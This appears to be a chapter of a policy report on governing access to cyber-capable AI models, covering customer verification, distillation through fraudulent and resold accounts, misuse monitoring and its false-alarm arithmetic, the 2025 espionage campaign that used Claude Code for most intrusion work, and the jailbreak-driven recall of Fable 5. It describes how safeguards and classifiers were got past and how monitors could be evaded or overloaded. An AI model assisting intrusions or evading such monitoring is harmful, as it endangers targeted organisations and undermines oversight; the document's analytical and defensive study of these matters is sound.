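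The purpose of the work is harder to check. Customers of both companies may test only systems they own or have permission to test. A model asked to probe a server usually cannot identify the server's owner, so the supplier relies on the customer's declaration and later monitoring. OpenAI says that wider access requires more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

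The last layer is the customer's own security, because a thief with a verified employee's login could use everything the employee can. OpenAI requires logins that a fake website cannot capture, and so does Anthropic for its upper tiers. Anthropic also restricts API keys, the codes that let a program use the model without anyone logging in. Until 15 December 2026, keys in the lowest tier must expire within seven days, and after that date the tier will not allow API keys. Many of these checks are weaker than they sound, because the customer attests to having the controls and the supplier may never inspect them.

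### Passing access on

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from passing access to others, which is awkward for an agency like ENISA. OpenAI limits trusted access to a customer's own internal work. Anthropic separately approves "managed services", in which only the approved organisation's staff use the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

A similar arrangement would let ENISA examine software for national governments without each government needing its own account. Anthropic would need to verify only one agency, but ENISA would decide whose software to examine first. The Next Web expects national agencies and banks to want direct access for this reason.

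### Why nationality was harder to verify

Reviewing a few hundred institutions is manageable because each has a public record, a known address and an official who can answer questions. In ENISA's case, agreeing on the terms took the most time, since nobody doubted that the agency was genuine. Individual review becomes harder as numbers grow. High demand has already made waits for Anthropic's second tier longer than planned, and in June the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need the most advanced cybersecurity tools.

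The June directive required Anthropic to exclude people by nationality, including foreigners working for American companies. Anthropic could not do this reliably, which is why it disabled both models for every user, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. A payment card and a network address suggest where someone is but do not establish citizenship, and one corporate account may serve thousands of employees of many nationalities.

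Checking documents is possible on a larger scale. Anthropic already asks individual applicants for official photo identification and sometimes a live selfie, and it aims to decide within two days. But it accepts driving licences, which often don't show nationality. To enforce the directive, it would have needed passports or similar documents from every user of a publicly available service, including people using corporate accounts, and some assurance that the same people kept using the accounts.

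### Fraudulent accounts and resold access

Strict checks on a few customers do not protect a model that the supplier also sells to the public. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from distilling Claude to build competing systems.

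The three developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

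Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The developers got around this through resellers, who open many accounts and sell access to them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it. The campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, so limiting each account's requests, a defence Shevlane had suggested, would do little unless new accounts were hard to get.

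Fraudsters most often gained access through accounts for education, security research and start-ups. Anthropic said it had tightened verification for all three. In schemes like these, a supplier relaxes its usual rules for a deserving group, and a programme for poorer countries could attract the same abuse.

The copying continued. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic told two American senators in a June letter that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had conducted 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that by September the company was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so the totals should not be added together,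 and better detection may explain some of the increase.

These figures come from Anthropic, which is accusing its competitors, and they support its case for tighter export controls on AI chips. The company says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and account details that matched particular staff, but it did not publish the underlying records. None of the three developers had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusation.

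The restricted models have a better public record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, a distillation case. This is weak evidence that strict admission works, because the report describes only notable cases that Anthropic caught, and these models were either newly released or had few users.

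### Distillation and a promise not to build rivals

Some versions of an AI bargain would ask recipients not to build frontier models of their own and offer them hosted access in return. A recipient could use that access to break the promise by distilling the hosted model into one of its own. Customer verification does little to prevent this, because a recipient state would be an approved customer using accounts in its own name.

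A rough calculation shows how little computing the copying might need. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges from February yielded 1,000 tokens of usable text, or 1.6 × 10^10 tokens in all. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, further training of an existing 70-billion-parameter model on all of it would take:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^10) ≈ 7 × 10^21 FLOP

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues requires approval only for training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, so this run would not need it. The run would take roughly two weeks on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. On the same assumptions, training on the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and would need approval.

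The resulting model might not match the original, because it could learn only from the answers it was given and a weak starting model would limit how much it learned. But even a partial copy would reduce the supplier's leverage. Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the recipient published the copy's weights, criminals could use it too.

The copying would be hard to detect at a national scale. Anthropic looks for very large numbers of similar requests aimed at a narrow set of abilities, but a tax office that sends a million forms through a model also produces repetitive traffic. If 10 million people in a country each made one request a day, they would generate more than three times the Alibaba campaign's peak traffic, and a copying effort could hide inside it. A low cap on requests would make hiding harder but would also remove much of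 the benefit that persuaded the country to join. The supplier could instead ask to inspect the recipient's training runs, which would bring back the kind of intrusive checks that nuclear agreements rely on.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that current American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. A supplier can close the accounts it finds being used for distillation, but whoever collected the answers keeps them.

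### Who decides which defenders get access

Even perfect verification would leave the political objection that a company or a single government decides who gets the best means of defending themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It adds that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they think are too dangerous for general sale, while both are considering stock market listings.

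Even a sensible rule can favour some defenders over others. Ranking them by Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack could affect puts a large software company ahead of a small country's hospital system, although an attack on the hospitals might be a national disaster. Choosing among governments would be harder still. For example, if two factions in a disputed state each claimed to be protecting its power grid, Anthropic would have no public mandate to decide between them.

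Giving the decision to the US government creates other problems. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign defenders and AI safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation countries would need in a shared crisis, and that frequent policy changes make matters worse. In one summer, Europeans complained first about Anthropic leaving EU institutions out and then about the US government interrupting the offer.

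Anthropic's main defence is that general release would have been worse. In June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model with Mythos's full abilities to the public. Checking and repairing flaws also takes longer than finding them, so defenders needed a head start. These are good reasons to restrict access, but they do not show that Anthropic should choose who gets it.

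By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When the maintainer of a widely used program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including outsiders. These repairs help Europe with common software but much less with systems that only a European government or bank uses.

The October programme partly answers the complaint about favouritism, because its requirements are public and organisations can apply. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic judges the second application too. Anthropic and the American government jointly review every application for the top tier, so a European team that wants to test a power grid with the least restricted version needs to satisfy both.

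A second American supplier makes Europe less dependent on any one company, but gives it little protection against another US export order. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra before it received Mythos 5. OpenAI reportedly limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request.

Several proposals would share the decision more widely. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. The German Marshall Fund proposes common standards among allied countries and a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access. It argues that the United States needs these allies because some control essential parts of the chip supply chain. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should take part in the process so that they apply similar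 standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The working group would give its members some protection against sudden decisions in Washington, but countries with neither a chip industry nor a close alliance would still depend on rules made by others.

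## Monitoring for misuse and the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

Verification limits who may use a model, but an approved customer can still misuse it. A supplier that hosts the model can monitor its use for signs of misuse. Anthropic has published a detailed account of one such case, an espionage campaign it detected in September 2025. The attackers used Claude through accounts, as ordinary customers do, without stealing the model or breaking into Anthropic's systems. The case therefore tests monitoring against a capable and well-funded user.

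### The campaign and the ten-day response

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed that a handful succeeded.

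The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that let the model carry out most of an intrusion by itself. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per hacking campaign by Anthropic's estimate. In one example, the model worked on a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person reviewed the results in five to 20 minutes. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

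Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several a second, far faster than human hackers could work. Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended. It closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations "as appropriate" and shared information with the authorities and industry partners.

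Before the response was complete, the attackers had collected passwords, copied private data and created hidden accounts that would let them back into a victim's systems. Anthropic also found evidence that they had handed continuing access to other teams. Closing the Claude accounts took away the attackers' tool but could not recover the data or lock them out of the victims' networks. Only the victims could lock the attackers out, so the warnings probably helped the victims more than the account closures did.

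The report gives no start date, so readers cannot judge how quickly the monitoring worked. It also names no victims and lists no network addresses or malicious files for other defenders to look for, although Anthropic did publish such details for several later cases. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous uses of its models, repeated the main findings under oath in December 2025, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). His testimony adds some support, but the evidence still comes from one company's records.

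Monitoring stopped the group from using the accounts Anthropic had found, but only after some of the spying had succeeded. At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen predicted that such attackers would find other ways to get the technology even if American companies kept them out. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the group's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals acting alone.

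### From an alert to a closed account

Monitoring runs in stages, and each stage should pass on fewer cases than it receives. In the first stage, a classifier checks each exchange on its own and can block it or flag it for closer review. These checks are fast enough to cover all traffic, but a single exchange often contains too little information to distinguish an attack from honest work.

Other software therefore looks for patterns across an account, or across several accounts that seem linked. Much of this work uses metadata, such as the time and location of requests, instead of their text. When Anthropic investigates illicit copying, it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

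Investigators then examine the cases the software flags. They have to consider innocent explanations, because a company testing its own defences may send many of the same requests as a criminal. In an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic says it found them through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. In the espionage case, the investigators also used Claude to sort through the very large amount of data.

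If the supplier confirms the suspected misuse, it can close the account. When it is less certain, it can ask for proof of identity first. Anthropic can require this when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

The last stage is to share the findings with victims, the authorities and other companies. Each AI company sees only how its own models are used, and attackers often use models from several companies. When Anthropic shut down a network of fake dating apps, for example, it told other AI developers whose models the network had used for different parts of the work. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has encouraged such sharing by giving companies some legal protection when they pass on data about threats. Representative Shri Thanedar warned at the December 2025 hearing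 that the law would expire the following month.

An AI bargain would also need rules about who receives a warning. A supplier in one country might find that a customer in a second had attacked a company in a third, and the supplier's government might prefer to keep that secret.

### False alarms among honest users

Attackers are rare among a popular model's users, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one account in 100,000 is malicious, and that the detector flags 99 percent of malicious accounts and 0.1 percent of honest ones. The share of alerts that are real is:

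share real = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of accounts that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With these numbers, about 1 percent of alerts are real. If one account in 1,000 is malicious, the same detector produces alerts that are real about half the time.

The table applies this to a service with 10 million accounts and a restricted service with 100,000 verified accounts. All figures are illustrative.

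| | Open service | Verified users only | Verified users, with 90 of the 100 attackers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Real alerts | 99 | 99 | 10 |
| False alerts | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1% | 50% | 9% |

The verified service in the middle column has a higher proportion of attackers than the open one because verification there has stopped no attackers and has only removed 9.9 million people who had no need for the model's riskier abilities. Removing them is enough to make an alert far more informative.

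Verification should also turn some attackers away, as in the last column. The share of real alerts then falls to 9 percent, but investigators have only 110 alerts to read, compared with about 10,100 on the open service. At an hour per alert, one person could get through the 110 in less than three weeks, while the 10,100 would take more than five years. Monitoring depends on verification mainly to keep the number of alerts small enough for people to examine properly.

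A second automatic check can provide some of the same benefit by removing false alerts. If the supplier ran one on the open service's alerts, and it kept 90 percent of the real ones and 1 percent of the false ones, about 47 percent of the remaining alerts would be real. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both may flag a genuine security tester as an attacker, so the true figure would probably be lower.

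Verification also helps less when an attacker takes over an honest customer's access, because the supplier has verified the customer's identity, not the attacker's. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacker's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners. In another case, a criminal group used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

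### Published weights on someone else's servers

All of these stages require someone other than the user to have a record of the requests. Publishing a model's weights does not always remove that record, because many people use open-weight models through a hosting service instead of downloading them.

In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found malware in emails sent to government officials with an attachment that looked like a ministry document. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, the malware contacted Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through the API of the hosting company Hugging Face. The model turned written descriptions into commands, which the malware used to examine the infected computer and steal information. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue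 of attack methods, describes it as the first known malware to query language models as part of an attack.

CERT-UA linked the emails to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, "with a moderate level of confidence", according to the alert quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*. MITRE's later entry attributes the software to the group without that qualification.

Alibaba was not running the model, so it could not monitor this use. The hosting service was much better placed to do so because requests from infected computers passed through its API, where a host can log them, check them with a classifier and cut off the account behind them. But the first warning came from the Ukrainian team, which had found the emails.

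The attackers did not need a hosting company to run a model. At one byte per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip. If the group had run the model on its own server, no outside host would have received the software's requests. A victim's network records might have shown a connection to an unfamiliar address, but only the attackers would have had the requests themselves. Researchers who count terrorist plots involving altered models face the same gap in the records.

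Hosting services are thus a useful place to control misuse by people who value convenience more than secrecy. States in an AI bargain could require hosts on their territory to keep records and screen requests, even for models that anyone may download. This monitoring would be much weaker than a single supplier's, because a user banned by one host can find the same model at another, perhaps in a country outside the agreement.

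### The British warning of November 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the recent use of cheap models in attacks. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated frameworks designed for authorised security testing, and the harm to victims ranged from outages to compromised systems.

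*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the NCSC said the attackers could work quickly, persistently and at low cost by combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A supplier cannot monitor open models that attackers run privately. Illegal resellers depend on access to hosted models, so their customers' requests still reach a supplier that might detect them. The NCSC's statement does not show how many of the attacks used open models and how many used resellers.

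Eric Loui, a threat analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He said even older, freely available models such as DeepSeek's could be powerful in a good framework. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent working from very simple instructions took 90 minutes to find and exploit a weakness.

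*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy for victims to detect, although the NCSC cautioned that this might change if the makers of future frameworks prioritised stealth.

That noise matters more when attackers run their own copy of a model, because defenders have to rely on what reaches their own networks. Each victim sees only its own part of a campaign, and a hospital or town council may have nobody monitoring its network. The supplier of a hosted model, by contrast, may see the attack being prepared and can warn several targets together, as Anthropic did in 2025.

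### A government in a foreign supplier's records

Monitoring is hardest to negotiate when the customer is a state, because the records that let a supplier detect espionage would also tell it a great deal about a government that used the model honestly. For instance, a ministry that asked the model to check its computer systems for security flaws would give a foreign company a list of the flaws it hadn't yet fixed. The supplier's own government might then demand that list.

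Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse gives examples of what a supplier can see. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites, and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Another customer was handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and this customer's requests exposed working login details for a Russian government database.

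These users had not agreed to send anything to an American company, and Anthropic was investigating what it regards as illicit copying of its model. A government considering a hosted model will still notice that Anthropic's staff could identify such material and that the company published a description of it. Anthropic also says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities where appropriate, and a recipient state would have good reason to ask which authorities and in what circumstances.

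American negotiators would find it awkward to ask another country's ministries to let an American company read their requests, because Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's requests.

### Monitoring without reading everything

A supplier could monitor only metadata. Anthropic inferred how much of the 2025 campaign was automated partly from the speed and number of requests, and from the large difference between the amount of data going into the model and the text coming out. A supplier can measure all of these without reading the text. Companies already use metadata this way, but they can usually read the text when something looks wrong. Without that option, a supplier would have trouble telling an intrusion from a ministry's routine bulk work.

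Another design would run both the model and the classifier inside a sealed computing environment, and only an alert would leave it. This technique, called confidential computing, can hide a customer's requests from a data centre's operator, just as it can hide a supplier's weights from the owner of the building. Before sending any requests, the recipient could use the hardware to confirm which software was running.

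The components of this design exist, and cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who do not want the cloud operator to see their data. Claude Gov's risk scores were close to the monitoring component, but Anthropic could not see them. Using sealed monitoring to enforce a promise between states would require the recipient to let at least some alerts out.

The supplier would then face the base-rate problem again. Many or most alerts are false, so an alert without the text behind it is weak evidence, and a government accused of misuse could deny it. Someone therefore has to read at least the flagged requests. If a government sent a million innocent requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, the reader would see 1,000 innocent government documents or questions every day. A less sensitive classifier would expose fewer but would also miss more misuse.

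The recipient might accept monitoring if someone outside the supplier, such as its own cybersecurity agency, reviewed the alerts and reported confirmed cases. This should work fairly well against criminals who have broken into a ministry's account, because the agency also wants to catch them. It would do little about diversion, since the agency would be reporting on its own government.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon uses a different compromise, in which the reviewers are OpenAI employees with US security clearances. This shows that a military can accept some outside review. But OpenAI and the Pentagon are both American, and few governments would give the same clearances to a foreign company's staff.

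An international body could review the alerts instead, but it would have to be created. Nuclear inspection is a partly tested model, because IAEA inspectors examine sensitive sites, must protect what they learn there, and work in countries that may object to particular inspectors. But they mostly count and measure material, while a reviewer of AI requests would have to read a government's work and judge its purpose. States would probably accept this kind of review more readily for a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids, than for every use a supplier's policy forbids.

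## Patching and recall in the June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Monitoring can show a supplier that a customer is misusing a model, but closing the customer's account will not fix a fault in the model or its safeguards. When there is such a fault, the supplier has to patch it, recall the model, or do both. Anthropic did both with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, following the American government's intervention three days after the release.

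### From release to restoration

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for Project Glasswing partners. Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards across a wide range of forbidden tasks. They found none, although Anthropic acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the American government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

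Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

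*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon to operate. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known flaws.

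At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that military intelligence organisations in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but did not explain how.

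Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours, because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check nationality. Even if it had known every account holder's nationality, it would not have known who was behind the many requests that come from software with no person logged in. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that a company may have built a model into sales tools, coding systems or autonomous agents that its foreign staff use indirectly. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

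The government first eased the order on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the approval included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In effect, the government replaced a test of each user's nationality with a check on each institution, which Anthropic could carry out. Fable 5 remained offline. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

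### The classifiers and the patch

Fable 5's classifiers check requests and answers for signs of dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. At launch, when a classifier flagged something, the system told the user and passed the request to Opus 4.8. In early data, more than 95 percent of sessions never triggered this fallback.

The hard cases are requests that could serve attack or defence. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block everything in the most dangerous group, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, because a classifier cannot determine who has permission. A third group carries little risk and includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Routine work such as debugging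 should get through.

No classifier draws these lines perfectly, so Anthropic blocks some requests that it expects to be harmless. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin. For example, if a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for risk and most harmful ones score above 70, lowering the blocking threshold from 70 to 40 would catch a harmful request that scores 65, but it would also block many harmless ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

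A jailbreak that reaches only into the safety margin unlocks something the supplier would have been fairly content to allow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's technique was minor in this way and exposed only routine defensive work. An outsider who sees a jailbreak succeed has little way of knowing whether it is minor.

Anthropic nonetheless worked with the government to train a new classifier that would block the behaviour Amazon had reported. It stops that specific technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

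The figure does not measure protection against other jailbreaks, and even with a 99 percent block rate, repeated attempts can succeed. If 1 percent of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. On a hosted service, though, the supplier can see the failed attempts. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of this class so that it can investigate such patterns.

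The patch's new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did, so users lose some work. Anthropic has not published the size of the increase. A recipient government would have no say in this trade-off, although its own programmers would lose some work too.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several weaker models could identify the same flaws. These included Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the report's single exploit demonstration. If these results are correct, the recall took very little capability away from attackers, because they could download Kimi K2.7 and find the same flaws.

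However, the comparison covers only the flaws that appeared in the report. A prompt that gets Fable 5 to find an easy flaw might also get it to find a hard one that no other model could, and testing weaker models on the easy flaw would not reveal this. Anthropic says the technique did not unlock such abilities, but the government has not published its own evidence on this.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted one with its Glasswing partners, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores for four things:

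- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks the same technique works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

If the first score is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which assessors can raise. They might do so if no quick fix exists, or if the technique has produced a single very dangerous flaw in widely used software.

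Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The severity of a jailbreak in a hosted model therefore falls as open-weight models improve, even if the hosted model's behaviour does not change. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would probably rate CJS-0.

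Anthropic's proposed scale is convenient for the company, since the episode that shut down its product would score so low on it. But the principle is reasonable, and others have proposed similar designs. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, also recommends asking how dangerous the unlocked content is compared with what is already available, and how widely people could reproduce the technique. It would add a separate measure of whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task by an autonomous agent. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

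Who applies the scale is more contentious. Gleave, who has tested models for many leading developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they listen to reports but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee to act. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack and its variants, and try them on models across the industry. That would help fill the gap in Anthropic's comparison, though a foreign recipient might not regard an American intelligence agency as a neutral judge.

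### Loosening the biology safeguards

A supplier can also patch a hosted model to loosen its restrictions. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, because Anthropic thought the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Students and doctors asking ordinary questions got a weaker model instead.

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, took comments from internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. Fable 5 can now help to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker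 model, which by August was Opus 5. Researchers who need help in those areas have to go through a verification programme.

A developer that publishes weights could also release a more permissive version later, but it could not recall that version if the change proved to be a mistake.

### What the government got in return

Lutnick lifted the controls in exchange for promises from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Lutnick's letter records that the company agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to it. The department may reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these promises.

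Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments. It will give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and will assign technical staff to help with the tests. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and let it test the fixes. It will also set up teams and provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

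This resembles the central exchange in an AI bargain, where access depends on safety commitments, but here the supplier made the commitments and its own government controlled the access. The threat of a long shutdown put strong pressure on Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some of the cooperation predated the dispute, so the recall did not cause all of it.

The promise to report malicious activity also matters to other countries. If Anthropic found an attack coming from a foreign ministry's account, it might now have to tell the US government, even if its contract with the ministry required confidentiality.

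### Is hosted access an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the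 order also covered Canadians and Germans.

Both grounds apply only if something is exported or transferred. Under the "deemed export" rule, American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably count as an export, but it is much less clear that giving the engineer the model's answer to a question would.

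Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable 5 probably does not count as an export. Users see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that using cloud software remotely, without any transfer of the underlying technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

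Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for a tool used in cyberattacks. This theory best supports blocking particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from getting out, which was the factual point in dispute. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers.

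The government could also argue that access to the model resembles a slow transfer of the technology, because it allows distillation. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers would support that argument. The object-code rule counts against it, because the law does not treat the possibility of laborious reconstruction as a release.

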